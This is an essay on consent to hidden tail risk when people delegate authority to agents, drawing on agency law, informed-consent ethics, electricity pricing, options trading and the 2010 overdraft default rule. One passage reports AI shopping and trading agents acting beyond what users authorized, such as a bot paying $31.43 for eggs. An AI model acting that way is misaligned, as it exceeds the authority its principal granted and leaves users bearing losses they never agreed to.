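# Consent to Hidden Tail Risk When People Delegate Authority to Agents

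## Authorizing a risk without seeing its size

People often let a contract, a firm or a piece of software commit their money for them. A landlord lets a managing agent sign leases, a household takes an electricity plan whose price follows the market, and some ordinary customers now let AI systems trade and shop for them. People who give such permission usually have a fair idea of what to expect in a normal month, but not in a rare bad one. The cost of a bad month may depend on a clause that hardly anyone reads, or on a choice the agent has not made yet. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether a person who agrees without seeing the size of that loss has meaningfully consented to it.

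### Principals, agents and worst cases

The *principal* is the person on whose behalf someone else acts, and who has to honour the result. The *agent* is the person, firm or AI system that acts. Lawyers use "agent" more narrowly. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American common law, agency exists only where both sides agree that one will act for the other and under the other's control. DeMott and Tan (2025) point out in *An Overview of Agency Doctrine* that things businesspeople call agents may fall outside the legal definition. Software falls outside it. As Riedl and Desai (2025) observe in *AI Agents and the Law*, nobody can make a program pay damages, so calling it an agent describes its job but doesn't determine who pays.

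*Delegated authority* is the range of acts by which an agent can bind its principal. It nearly always includes acts the instructions don't mention, because no one can spell out everything. Riedl and Desai imagine a principal who wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. for no more than $100. An agent who picks a $95 courier over a $75 one has probably stayed within that authority, but one who spends $150 has exceeded it.

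*Exposure* means the losses a person could suffer under commitments already made. *Tail risk* is the chance of a rare loss far larger than usual, named for the thin outer end of a graph of possible results.

A commitment's *worst-case loss* is the most it can cost, which may be fixed at the start, large but finite, or unlimited. Someone who pays $50 for a concert ticket can lose only that $50. Someone who guarantees a friend's $30,000 debt will probably pay nothing but could owe all of it. Someone who promises to deliver 100 shares next month at $50 each, without owning any, loses $100 for every dollar the price rises above $50, and a share price has no ceiling. That person paid nothing on the day of the promise, so a cap on spending would not have prevented it. Losses can also add up through repetition, so an agent allowed to buy any number of $50 tickets can lose far more than $50.

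### A plan that looks good for three years

Suppose a household can switch to a plan that saves it $20 a month but carries a 0.5% chance each month of a $5,000 bill. The bill costs an average of 0.005 × $5,000, or $25 a month, so the household loses about $5 a month on average. Most households that switch will not find this out for years, because the chance of going 36 months without a bill is 0.995³⁶, or about 83%. If the bills strike households independently, then after three years roughly 835 of 1,000 customers have saved $720 and had no bill. About 151 have had one bill and are $4,280 down, and the other 14 have had at least two.

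The 835 customers have some reason from experience to think the plan is good, but it is weaker than it feels. A plan with the same saving but a $5,000 bill only once in 2,000 months would be good, leaving the customer $17.50 a month ahead on average. Customers would have three clean years 98% of the time under that good plan and 83% of the time under the bad one. If a customer initially thought she was equally likely to have either plan, she should now put the chance that she has the good one at about 54%. On the bad plan, it would take eleven and a half years for her chance of having received the bill to reach 50%. Her clean record also gives her no information about the bill's size. If the bill were $50,000, the bad plan would lose $230 a month on average, but her 36 statements would look the same.

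A company with 10,000 such customers can learn the odds much sooner than she can, because it sends out about 50 of the $5,000 bills every month. But if a single event, such as a storm or a market crash, hits all the customers at once, her neighbours will have had no bills either until the month when everyone gets one, and the company may have no such month in its records.

Psychologists have found that people rely too much on this sort of record. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) reviews experiments on two ways of learning about a gamble. Most people choose a sure loss of 3 over a 10% chance of losing 32 when experimenters describe the odds, but most take the gamble when they learn the same odds by trying the options, as if the rare loss mattered less than it does.

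Part of the explanation is that someone who tries an option a few times may never see the rare result. But *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (Mason, Ludvig and colleagues, 2023) found the same preference for the risky option in students who had seen the rare result repeatedly. One door always lost them 4 points. Another lost them nothing nine times in ten and 40 points otherwise, so the average loss was the same. The students saw the result of both doors after every choice, and in the second half of the experiment they still chose the risky door 79% of the time. The size of the loss had a small effect, as students gambled 91% of the time in a matching task where the rare bad result was only a missed gain. A 10% chance of losing points is very different from a 0.5% chance of losing $5,000, so these figures are better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size.

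Insurance markets fit the pattern. According to the meta-analysis *Valuing insurance against small probability risks* (2024), demand for voluntary cover against rare disasters is low even at prices below the average payout, and people who have never suffered such a loss tend to want less of it. Some of them may be counting on government aid, so misjudged odds may not be the only reason for the low demand.

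### When a permission counts as consent

The fullest account of consent comes from medicine, where writers usually list five elements: the doctor discloses the risks, the patient understands them, nobody forces the choice, the patient is competent to make it, and the patient agrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* also stresses being able to change one's mind afterwards. Applied to financial decisions, these elements give a working definition of *meaningful consent*: agreement by someone who understands the material consequences, could refuse, and can withdraw in time for it to matter. Disclosure and competence also matter because understanding usually depends on them.

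Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, thought the five elements made a poor definition. A physician who needs a procedure can give informed consent to it without any disclosure, because she already knows the risks. On their account, informed consent is an autonomous authorization, in which a person intentionally authorizes someone to do something, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control by others. A patient who merely submits to a doctor's orders has assented but has not authorized anything. A person who authorizes something lends their own authority to another person and takes on some responsibility for what follows, and someone who does not realize this has not given an authorization.

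Authorization can be broad. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient could autonomously hand every treatment decision to her physician, though they think this is uncommon. So ignorance of particulars does not defeat consent; if it did, nobody could delegate anything. The problem with the $20 plan is that the customer, though she knows she is joining a plan and perhaps knows that bills vary, lacks the one fact that turns the bargain from good to bad. A common legal test in medicine is whether a reasonable patient would find the information pertinent. A 0.5% monthly chance of a $5,000 bill, set against a $20 saving, easily meets that test.

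Suppose a neighbour joins the same plan knowing that a rare bill may come, with no idea how large it would be, and agrees to pay it anyway. Some philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regard consent as valid when people know that their understanding is poor and prefer to go ahead. On that view, the neighbour can fairly claim to have consented, but the customer cannot, because she takes her three clean years as proof that the rare bill would be small. Her state of mind is probably more common.

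Other philosophers require less understanding. Bromwich and Millum (2013), in *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, argue that consent can be valid even if the person did not understand everything that the other side ought to disclose. Some hold that a fair opportunity to understand is enough, so a customer who skipped a clear page has still given valid consent. By contrast, *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, an article in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, argues that valid consent requires the person to understand what she is authorizing. Whether she meets that condition depends largely on how one describes what she authorized. The customer understands "this electricity plan" well enough but may not understand "a small chance every month of owing $5,000" at all.

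Medicine may also be too strict a model for household bills. Faden and Beauchamp reserved the term "informed consent" for treatment and research, though they granted that it could be stretched to acts like hiring an agent. In most commerce, a seller need not check that the buyer has understood, and someone who has sold a car cannot take it back after changing their mind. One good reason for this is that few people want a lecture before every purchase. But medical ethics uses a sliding scale. Its demands rise with the risk of the intervention and with how conflicted and unsupervised the practitioner is, so a nurse drawing blood owes far less explanation than a surgeon. For a household with $2,000 in savings, a $5,000 bill ranks high on such a scale.

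A signature can bind someone who meets none of these conditions. Faden and Beauchamp use the term "effective consent" for whatever satisfies an institution's rules. Under a North Carolina statute they cite, a signed form was valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even when the actual patient had not. A person can also authorize a procedure without giving legally effective consent. Their example is a well-informed nineteen-year-old who gives her twin a kidney in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one.

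American consumer law works much like the signed form. *Inflection Points in the Drafting of the Restatement of Consumer Contracts* (McCoy, 2025), by an adviser to the project, discusses the Restatement that the American Law Institute completed in 2024. Under the final text, standard terms bind a customer who had reasonable notice and a chance to read them, whether or not she did, and her remaining defences are often hard to prove. In a 2017 draft, set out in the ALI Adviser's *Adoption of Standard Contract Terms*, the drafters acknowledged that a consumer who clicks "I Agree" is usually aware only of the core of the deal, such as the price and the product. The saving on the $20 plan is part of that core, but the $5,000 bill probably is not.

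No one can check directly what every customer understands, so Faden and Beauchamp propose comparing sets of rules by their errors. Other things equal, one set is better than another if it yields more real authorizations, turns away fewer people who understand, and lets through fewer who do not. Turning people away is a real drawback. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) treats delegation to an AI agent as an exercise of the user's own autonomy, so on that view a rule that blocks the agent also blocks the user.

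Tail risk weakens the power to withdraw most of all. Under the Restatement, a principal can ordinarily revoke an agent's authority regardless of any agreement between them, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice. Revocation stops new commitments but does not remove the exposure from existing ones. A customer who has seen no losses also has nothing to prompt them to leave until a loss occurs, and leaving then will not cancel it.

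### Not knowing the contract and not knowing the agent

A person can fail to see how large a risk is in two ways, which have different remedies. *Contract ignorance* is not knowing how much a contract could cost. The terms determine the amount or how to calculate it, so somebody could in principle tell her. *Conduct ignorance* is not knowing what an agent will choose to do, which nobody can look up because the agent has not chosen yet.

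Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 with taxes and fees. The bot's choice went beyond what the user wanted, even though buying eggs involves no obscure clauses. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "agentic delegation failures" for such cases, in which an agent doesn't act as its user expected. Users seem to resent these failures more than ordinary mistakes. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose AI agent, the students regretted actions they had not authorized rather than incorrect output, and they wanted to confirm anything irreversible before the agent did it.

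A plain statement of the worst case can sometimes cure contract ignorance. For conduct ignorance, the nearest equivalent is a limit on what the agent may do, and how well that limit protects the principal depends on the worst act it permits. Suppose an agent may sign any one of twenty contracts, nineteen with a loss fixed at $50 and one with no limit on losses. The principal's worst case is then an unlimited loss, even if the agent never signs the twentieth contract. *Delegation Rights* (2026) defines a right to delegate to software that is revocable and limited to the user's own account privileges. This does restrict the kinds of act the agent may perform, but if the account already permits trades with unlimited losses, the user can pass that permission on to the agent.

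Most of the practical evidence comes from four cases. Variable-rate mortgages, whose interest rate changes with a market rate, show contract ignorance because a borrower can agree to the formula without knowing what payments it may produce. So does Griddy, a Texas retailer that charged households the wholesale price of electricity, because the market price set the bill and no agent had discretion over purchases. Retail options trading, in which ordinary investors buy and sell contracts tied to share prices, shows mainly contract ignorance, because customers usually pick each trade but may not understand that they can lose far more on an option they sell than they received for it. AI agents that trade and buy for ordinary customers can show both kinds of ignorance at once, because the customer may not know which commitments the agent will make or what those commitments could cost.

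## The case for disclosure and free choice

A common view is that once an adult knows how a product could hurt her, the decision to buy it is hers. The economist Matthew Kahn defended this view after the Texas freeze of 2021, in an interview with the free-market energy blog MasterResource. He wanted to pay households to opt in to plans with very high prices during a few critical hours, and described each customer as "free to choose (in the Milton Friedman sense)". He reasoned that each household has private information about whether it could cut back when the price rose.

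Supporters of disclosure and free choice argue that people are entitled to risk their own money and need no one's permission to invest it in a restaurant that will probably fail. They also argue that banning a volatile product often removes a cheaper option. Because people differ in how much risk they can bear, a rule that protects one household will make another pay for protection it doesn't need. Anyone who wants protection can buy a *hedge*, a contract that pays out when another commitment loses money.

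If a regulator banned the good version of the $20 plan, which brings a $5,000 bill once in 2,000 months, the ban would protect a family with $2,000 in the bank but cost a family with $50,000 an average of $17.50 a month.

But the family with $2,000 can lose only $2,000 of its own money. If it gets the bill, the other $3,000 must come from future wages or relatives, or else the company and its other customers absorb the loss. When the worst-case loss is unlimited, nobody has enough money to cover it, so other people bear part of the risk.

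### Electricity prices that follow the market

Economists have worked out this argument most fully for electricity. The cost of supplying power changes from hour to hour, but most households pay the same price at 3 a.m. as at 7 p.m. *Spot Pricing of Electricity* (Schweppe, Caramanis and colleagues, 1988) sets out a market built on spot prices, which reflect the value of power at a particular time and place. An earlier paper from Schweppe's group, *Homeostatic control* (1981), proposed having a computer in the customer's building schedule appliances as costs changed. The customer would direct the computer, and the utility would control nothing on the customer's side of the meter.

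Knittel (2026) argues in *Smart Meters, Dumb Prices* that each household should decide how much insurance to buy against high market prices. A fixed-rate contract is a market-price contract plus an insurance policy, and the premium is whatever the customer pays above the expected market-price bill. Most households never chose this insurance, and some may not need any. If a household's only worry is a $300 bill in a month when it budgeted for $150, the company can spread the year's costs over equal payments almost for free. Equal payments don't protect against a disaster, since a $5,000 bill spread over a year is still about $417 a month.

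Customers who drop the insurance should save money on average. The journalist Matt Yglesias, in Slow Boring's *A great idea that everyone hates* (2026), thinks the savings would be significant. But people who use most of their power at busy times would pay more at market prices. *Wealth Transfers from Implementing Real-Time Retail Electricity Pricing*, a study of 636 businesses in southern California, compared hourly prices with the peak and off-peak rates that the businesses already paid. Even with very volatile prices, the change in bills for 90% of them would have been between a 9% cut and a 14% rise. So a ban on market-linked prices removes an option that is cheaper for some customers and more expensive for others.

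Customers who choose volatile prices can use a hedge to buy back much of the protection of a flat rate. In *Customer Risk from Real-Time Retail Electricity Pricing*, Borenstein (2006) took four years of electricity use by 1,142 large businesses in northern California and calculated their bills under several tariffs, using simulated prices that went as high as $6,322 per megawatt-hour. The study measured each customer's worst surprise, the month furthest from what the season would predict, as a share of its average bill. This averaged 32% on a flat rate and 160% with hourly market prices. A simple hedge lowered it to 56%, removing over 80% of the extra volatility.

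The hedge is an advance purchase of a fixed amount of power. The customer pays the market price for anything she uses beyond that amount and gets the market price back for anything left over. In one of Borenstein's examples, a customer uses 4 units when the price is $8 and 6 units when it is $12, so her bill is either $32 or $72. If she buys 5 units in advance at $10 each, her bill is either $42 or $62. If she buys 10 units, more than she uses at either price, she pays $100 up front and gets $48 back in either case, so her bill is always $52. About 77% of the businesses would have had steadier bills if they had bought more power in advance than they expected to use.

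This protection depends on buying enough. Suppose a cold snap pushes the price to $900 and the customer's use to 8 units. If she has already bought 5 units, she owes $50 plus 3 × $900, or $2,750.

Electricity is a small cost for most of the businesses in the study, so they can absorb a high monthly bill more easily than a household can. Borenstein set the price of the hedge at the average market price over the same four years, including the spikes, but a real seller doesn't know how many spikes are coming. The study is good evidence that a fairly priced hedge works, but it doesn't show whether anyone would sell one at a fair price without knowing the odds.

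Most economists who favour market-linked prices do not want households to face them unprotected. In Knowledge Problem's *Prices, Commands, and the Flexible Grid, Part 1* (2026), the economist Lynne Kiesling points out that Schweppe's group paired spot prices with longer-term contracts that divided the risk. A market built on spot prices can also supply fixed-price contracts, caps and hedges, and Kiesling wants customers to choose among them. Customers could also set the highest price they will pay and let software act within that limit. On this view, the huge bills at Griddy, the Texas retailer, showed the hazards of one contract but did not show that every market-linked contract is as hazardous. Griddy had announced its own hedge for March 2021, but the storm hit before then.

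Capping prices need not reduce efficiency much. *The Efficiency of Dynamic Electricity Prices* (Hinchberger, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that market prices with a cap that applies in 5% of hours would keep over 90% of the efficiency gain from uncapped prices, and that a cap that applies in a quarter of hours would keep about two-thirds. These figures assume that customers can respond to fast-changing prices, which is most realistic where machines do it for them. If the estimates are roughly right, efficiency is a reason to let prices vary but not much of a reason to leave them uncapped, so the case for selling households uncapped contracts has to rest mainly on the customer's right to choose.

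Few households have made that choice. A former advocate of real-time pricing reported in Energy Central that only 2% of eligible customers in Illinois had picked it after more than 15 years, despite claims that most could save substantial sums. Perhaps customers value a steady bill more than economists expected, in which case free choice worked well. Or they may never have looked at the alternatives. The take-up figure fits both explanations, so it is hard to infer consent from what customers do.

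### Robinhood's letter on options

Brokers defend retail access to options in much the same way. Robinhood (2026), a brokerage with millions of retail customers, wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) the day before its April 16 roundtable on the options market. It said that options trading had "existed safely for decades" and that "there is no evidence to support additional regulation" that would restrict retail investors' access. It noted that customers use options to protect shares they own, to earn income, and to bet on a share price with less money up front. Options trading reached 15.2 billion contracts in 2025, the sixth record year in a row.

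These volumes are good evidence that people want options, but not that they know what they could lose. The letter contains no figures on customers' losses or understanding. Robinhood asks the SEC to assess gaps in the data before writing rules. That request is sensible, but it makes "no evidence" less reassuring, because the evidence could be in the missing data. A defender of free choice would reply that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people. That seems right for small losses but much less obvious for ruinous ones.

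The letter also describes a risk that a customer is unlikely to consider when she opens an account. Exchanges sometimes cancel a mistaken trade hours after it was made. A customer who thought she had closed a position may then find it open again, after the price has moved and she has stopped watching. Robinhood wants exchanges to decide faster and warn brokers promptly, which would help her more than additional disclosure in the account agreement.

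### Why disclosure often fails

The free-choice view depends on customers knowing the risk, and the usual way to inform them is a law requiring companies to disclose standard information. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, found several hundred such laws in just three American states and argued that mandated disclosure regularly fails. It works only if lawmakers pick the right facts, companies present them clearly, and customers read, understand and use them. Even if 70% of customers read the facts, 70% of those understood them, and 70% of those used them, only about a third of all customers would use the facts.

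Ben-Shahar and Schneider think most customers don't read disclosures. *TMI?*, Bubb's (2015) review of their book on disclosure, recounts some of their examples. A typical mortgage closing involves 49 disclosure documents, and the judge Richard Posner admitted to signing home-loan papers without reading them. Most people dislike making complicated decisions, and each new disclosure takes attention away from the others. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that simplifying disclosures doesn't solve the problem, because the underlying choices are complicated. An annual percentage rate reduces the cost of a loan to one number, but a borrower can't use it to work out what her payments will be if the interest rate changes.

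Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, concluded that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". One harm is that a useless form can replace a useful rule. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015), in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, want policymakers to work out which problems need regulation at all, and then what would help. The criticism of disclosure is therefore not a case for banning risky products.

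Bubb accepts much of this but would test disclosures one by one instead of giving up on them. When Los Angeles made restaurants post hygiene grades, food-borne illness fell by 20%. Similar grades in San Diego and New York had no health benefit, apparently because the inspections were poor. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, and a New York restaurant's score one year barely predicted its later scores. Makers of high-fat salad dressing typically left off nutrition labels until the United States required them, and sales of the fattiest dressings then fell.

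The timing of a warning also matters. Hinchberger and colleagues cite an experiment by Jessoe and Rapson in which easy access to information about price surges was essential for getting households to respond. A warning that arrives with the surge is more useful than one in the contract, provided the household can do without the power. A company could also personalize the warning by calculating the worst month from the customer's past use.

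These successes are weaker evidence about consent than they look. When Starbucks posted calorie counts, average calories per purchase fell by 6%, but a survey found no significant improvement in customers' knowledge of calories, though more of them mentioned calories or health when explaining their choices. That may be fine for public health, but a label's effect on a customer's behaviour doesn't show that she understood the risk.

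Frightening people has a similar drawback. In survey data that Bubb analysed, 41.5% of smokers underestimated the chance that smoking would kill them. A gruesome picture would tend to make their estimates more accurate but make the other 58.5% of smokers' estimates less accurate. A vivid story about a $5,000 electricity bill might likewise make customers who already worry too much worry even more.

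A company or regulator could settle the dispute for a given product by randomly assigning real customers to different disclosures and asking them a few weeks later how much they could lose. It should also check which customers change their minds. If a disclosure works, customers who couldn't pay the $5,000 should turn down the plan, or buy a hedge, more often than customers who could. If both groups sign up as often as they would without the disclosure, Ben-Shahar and Schneider are right about that disclosure. If both back away equally, it has probably scared people without helping them judge. Researchers have run experiments on mortgage disclosures, but Bubb notes that laboratory results predict real behaviour poorly and that regulators rarely test disclosures in the field.

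### From hearing about a risk to agreeing to it

Suppose the company did tell the customer about the $5,000 bill, on page nine. To conclude that she agreed to it, the company has to assume that she noticed the sentence, understood it, connected it to her own finances, and still wanted the plan when she could have refused. Her signature is evidence for, at most, the last of these assumptions.

A defender of free choice can answer that the person who skipped the disclosure chose not to read it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider themselves think that skipping most disclosures is sensible, and if so, it seems patronizing to treat her as a victim for doing it. This answer works if she knew roughly what sort of thing she was skipping, as the neighbour did who knew that a rare bill might come. But most people probably skip pages because they expect nothing worse than a $15 late fee.

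The option of buying a hedge does little for a customer who doesn't know she has anything to hedge. Customers who most underestimate the loss are therefore the most likely to go without protection, and a seller can't take their failure to buy it as proof that they were happy to bear the risk.

### Odds that nobody can state

So far the company has known the odds and only had to communicate them. Suppose instead that nobody knows how often the $5,000 bill will come. The plan breaks even if the bill comes once in 250 months (about 21 years), so the customer needs to know whether it will come more or less often than that. If one storm would hit every customer at once, the company would need about 62 years without a bill to rule out the break-even rate with 95% confidence, and the climate, the grid and the market rules would have to stay the same throughout.

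An honest company could still say, "You might owe $5,000, and we don't know how likely that is." A customer who hears this, believes it and could pay the $5,000 can meaningfully consent to risking a known amount at unknown odds. If the loss also has no limit, the company can't tell her the amount or the odds. She can agree to "whatever happens", but she can't compare that with a saving of $20 a month or with what she has in the bank.

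The price of a hedge would normally help her judge the plan. If an insurer offers to cover the bill for $3 a month, it presumably expects to pay less often than once in 1,667 months, and the plan looks good. If the insurer charges $30, the cover costs more than the plan saves. But an insurer that doesn't know the odds may add a large margin or refuse to quote, so she may get no useful price for the risk she understands least. A retailer might still offer her a fixed price. Wolak (2015) warned that a retailer who promises unlimited power at a fixed price runs a significant risk of bankruptcy, and its customers could lose their protection during the kind of storm they bought it for.

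## The case for limits and safe defaults

If many customers never read about the $5,000 bill, and others read about it but misjudge it, regulators could protect them whether or not they understand the risk. Some people who favour this approach want hard limits, which bind even customers who would rather do without them. Others want safe defaults, which customers start with but can drop.

### Why some limits should bind everyone

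One argument for hard limits is that a customer's consent to a deal is poor evidence that it is good for her when she can't estimate the possible loss. Letting her waive the limit doesn't solve this, because the waiver is another agreement to the same unknown loss. The argument applies where the seller could easily cap the loss, as an electricity company can when it writes a plan. It doesn't extend to marriage, where people also can't estimate what could go wrong, because nobody can offer them the same marriage with a cap on the losses. The argument therefore supports capping the loss and then letting the customer decide, but not banning the plan.

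A second argument for limits is that even customers who understand the risk perfectly may be risking other people's money. Suppose a woman with $2,000 in savings knows that the bad version of the plan carries a 0.5% monthly chance of a $5,000 bill. If she could escape the unpaid part through bankruptcy at no further cost, the bill would cost her an average of 0.005 × $2,000, or $10 a month. The plan saves her $20 a month, so she comes out $10 ahead, while whoever absorbs the other $3,000 loses an average of $15 a month. Better disclosure might make her more eager to join. Bankruptcy does have costs, so her real incentive is weaker, but she still can't waive a limit on behalf of relatives and creditors who never agreed to the risk.

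The third argument is that companies profit from risks that customers misjudge, and competition may not stop them. A rival that built the bad plan's $5,000 bill into its monthly price would look $25 a month more expensive, and customers who ignored the bill wouldn't see what the extra $25 bought.

A bank that covers a payment larger than the customer's balance usually charges an overdraft fee. According to internal bank documents cited in *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013), people who incur these fees don't expect to, so they don't look for a cheaper account. In 2006, the median fee at banks studied by a federal regulator was $27, and the median debit-card overdraft was about $20. If the customer repays the overdraft in a week, that fee is equivalent to an annual interest rate of over 7,000%. A company that earns this much from customers' mistakes has a strong reason to persuade them to sign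 waivers.

### Ban, cap or restriction

A *ban* stops companies from selling a product to anyone. A *cap* allows sales but makes the company or its insurer bear any loss above a set amount. Under a *restriction*, the customer still bears the whole loss, but only some people can buy, usually those who pass a test of wealth, experience or knowledge. Texas banned household electricity plans tied to the wholesale price, European regulators capped retail traders' losses on some products, and American mortgage law combines rate caps with a check on the borrower's ability to repay.

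A cap can separate good products from bad ones even if the regulator doesn't know the odds. Suppose the law capped the $5,000 bill at $500, so the company had to cover the other $4,500. On the bad plan, where the bill has a 0.5% chance of arriving each month, this would cost the company an average of $22.50 per customer per month. If it passed that on, the $20 saving would become a $2.50 surcharge and almost nobody would join. On the good plan, where the bill comes once in 2,000 months on average, the cap would cost only $2.25 and customers would still save $17.75. A company that knew its odds would therefore drop the bad plan and keep selling the good one.

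This works less well if the company doesn't know its odds, or if one storm hits all its customers. A company with 10,000 customers would then have to pay $45 million at once, and it couldn't honour the cap if it went bankrupt. The regulator would also need to check that the company had enough capital or insurance.

How well a restriction works depends on the test used to decide who may buy. A wealth test stops most losses from falling on other people, but it admits rich customers who don't understand what they are buying. A knowledge test keeps those customers out but would admit the woman with $2,000, who understands the plan very well. A ban is easier to enforce than either test, but it also stops people from buying the good plan. A ban makes most sense when capping the worst losses would leave the product with little value.

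### Why people keep the setting they start with

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the law professor Cass Sunstein prefer to leave the choice open. A nudge changes what people tend to choose without forbidding any option or greatly changing their financial incentives, and it must be easy and cheap to avoid. Under a safe default, the household would start with the $500 cap and could remove it with a phone call. The default is meant to suit most people, so that only those with a clear reason to change it will do so.

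The best-known evidence comes from retirement saving. In one study that Willis describes, over 85% of new staff took part in the retirement plan when employers enrolled them automatically, nearly double the share before the change.

People stick with defaults partly out of inertia. In a survey of employees who had kept their retirement plan's default, 38% said one reason was that they never got around to choosing. People also tend to blame themselves more when a bad result follows from something they did than from doing nothing. Some parents decline a vaccine for their child even though they know that going without it is riskier.

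Defaults can also look like advice. In the same survey, 20% of the employees thought their employer had endorsed the default. Changing a setting also takes effort, and 19% of the employees did not know they could change it. When telephone customers had to ask for a wire-maintenance plan, 44% bought it, but over 80% did when companies included it unless customers cancelled.

Without these forces, defaults may do very little. In one experiment, people could switch options immediately and for free, had no reason to read the default as advice, and could not put off the decision. Labelling an option as the default had little or no effect on their choices. This is a problem for safe defaults in consumer products, because the seller usually designs the form and talks to the customer, and so can weaken these forces.

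### The overdraft rule of 2010

American regulators tried a safe default in a market where companies had good reason to undo it. Under a Federal Reserve rule that took effect in 2010, banks could no longer charge for overdrafts on cash-machine withdrawals and one-off debit-card purchases unless the customer had opted in. For customers who did nothing, the bank would usually decline the payment without charging a fee. The regulators cited the retirement research. To prevent evasion, they required banks to get active consent, describe the fees in a separate notice, and offer the same account terms to customers who said no. The rule did not cover cheques or regular payments such as rent.

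Overdraft fees are small and frequent, and no agent chooses the purchases, so the overdraft case is evidence about whether a default lasts when a company tries to undo it. It is only indirect evidence about rare, ruinous losses.

Most customers kept the default. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Study of Overdraft Programs* (2013) found that 16.1% of accounts at the large banks it studied had opted in to overdraft coverage by the end of 2011. The rate was 22.3% for accounts opened that year, and at some banks it passed 50% for new accounts in 2012.

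But the customers who had paid the most in fees were the most likely to opt in. The table groups accounts by their overdrafts and returned payments in the first half of 2010, before the rule took effect. The last two columns give the average change in fees per account from the first half of the year to the second, for accounts open all year.

| Overdrafts and returned payments, January–June 2010 | Share of accounts | Opted in by December | Change in fees if opted in | Change in fees if not |
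|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 11.3% | not given | not given |
| 1 to 3 | 10.3% | 27.1% | +$28 | −$20 |
| 4 to 10 | 5.6% | 34.6% | +$6 | −$114 |
| More than 10 | 3.1% | 44.7% | −$107 | −$453 |

About 60% of the accounts that opted in had no recent overdrafts, so most people who left the default probably had little to lose. The heavy users in the bottom row had far more at stake. At the two banks with the highest rates, an average of 65.6% of heavy users opted in, compared with 16.2% at the two lowest. The banks had somewhat different customers, but a gap that wide suggests the way a bank presented the choice mattered a lot.

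In 2011, overdraft and returned-payment fees averaged $196 on accounts that had opted in and $28 on the others. In 2014, the CFPB used a different measure and reported almost $260 a year against just over $35. These gaps exaggerate the effect of opting in, because people who overdraw a lot are more likely to opt in. The changes in the table are a better guide. Even heavy users who opted in paid $107 less in the second half of the year, perhaps because some of them had just had an unusually bad six months. Heavy users who kept the default saved about $347 more than those who opted in, or roughly half their earlier fees. The true effect may be smaller if people who expected more overdrafts were more likely to opt in.

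Willis thinks the rule failed badly at its main aim of helping people who overdraw often. That seems a little harsh, since about 55% of these heavy users kept the default and probably saved hundreds of dollars each. But the rule did much less for the other 45%, and opting in was a poor bargain for many of them.

*Data Point* (Low, Nagypál and colleagues, 2017) compared customers with more than ten overdrafts or returned payments a year, who held 9% of accounts but paid 79% of the fees. In this group, the median customer who had opted in had only four more overdrafts a year than the median customer who had not, but paid 13 more fees. Banks sometimes let a payment through for a customer who has not opted in, but they can't charge for it. The 13 fees come to about $440, or $110 for each extra overdraft, at the average fee of $34 given in *Overdraft Report Disclosure Prototypes From CFPB*, a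 summary by the law firm Manatt.

### How banks undid the default

Banks weakened each of the forces that normally keep people in a default. Willis describes how they removed the effort of opting in by letting customers do it at a cash machine or on a stamped postcard. New customers had to tick a yes or no box, so they could not keep the default by doing nothing. Some banks kept asking until the customer agreed. In one survey, almost half of those who had opted in said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing.

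Banks also used inertia by approaching existing customers before the rule took effect, while everyone still had overdraft coverage, and urging them not to lose it. One employee said that nearly everyone agreed once staff explained that opting in would keep the account as it was. Some banks also used implied advice, telling customers that most people preferred to have the coverage.

Many customers opted in by mistake. Nearly two-thirds of those who opted in said that one reason was to avoid bouncing paper cheques, which the rule didn't affect. Sixty percent wanted to avoid a fee for declined card payments, but there was no such fee. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021), in *Rethinking Nudge*, call this "uninformed opt-out". They argue that people may leave a default more readily when a choice is hard to understand.

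Willis expects a default to fail when a company strongly opposes it and can reach the customer while she chooses, and when the customer finds the choice confusing and has no firm preference. All of these conditions could hold for the $20 plan if the company earned more from customers without the cap. Experience might protect the customer even less than it protected the heavy overdrafters, who had at least paid the fee many times.

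Credit cards had a similar default. Issuers needed a customer's consent before charging her for going over her credit limit, and other rules capped those fees at about $35 a month. Most issuers decided that the capped fees weren't worth a campaign to get customers to opt in. So a hard limit can make a default more durable by reducing what the company gains from undoing it. It also reduces how much customers lose if they leave the default by mistake.

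*US bank overdraft fees jump 9% to four-year high, data shows* (Gandel and Gillison, 2026) reports that in 2025 Congress repealed a CFPB rule that would have capped most overdraft fees at $5, before the rule took effect. Banks then collected $1.6 billion in overdraft fees in the third quarter of 2026, the most in four years but well below the record. It is hard to tell how much the repeal contributed, because some economists see the rise as a sign of strained household finances. In 2022, without a cap, Citi had abolished its overdraft fee, and Bank of America had cut its own from $35 to $10 after a critical CFPB report.

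### The charge of paternalism

A common objection to both hard limits and safe defaults is that they treat adults as unable to run their own lives. Defenders of safe defaults have a fairly good answer, because some rule has to apply to a customer who has expressed no wish, and if regulators don't choose it, the company will. Having no cap is also a default, and it can leave the customer with a $5,000 bill.

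Hard limits are more difficult to defend. Where they protect creditors and relatives, they aren't paternalistic, since nobody has a right to gamble with other people's money. But a hard limit also overrides an informed customer who could pay the $5,000 herself and wants to take the risk, though it interferes with her less than a ban would because she can still buy the plan.

Supporters of limits can reply that many customers want them too. In a 2012 survey of people who had overdrawn in the past year, over 75% said they would rather have a card payment declined than pay a $35 fee. But the Consumer Bankers Association, which represents banks, cites a finding that fewer than 10% of frequent overdrafters said they would give up the purchase instead of overdrawing. People's answers probably depend on whether they picture the fee or the declined card.

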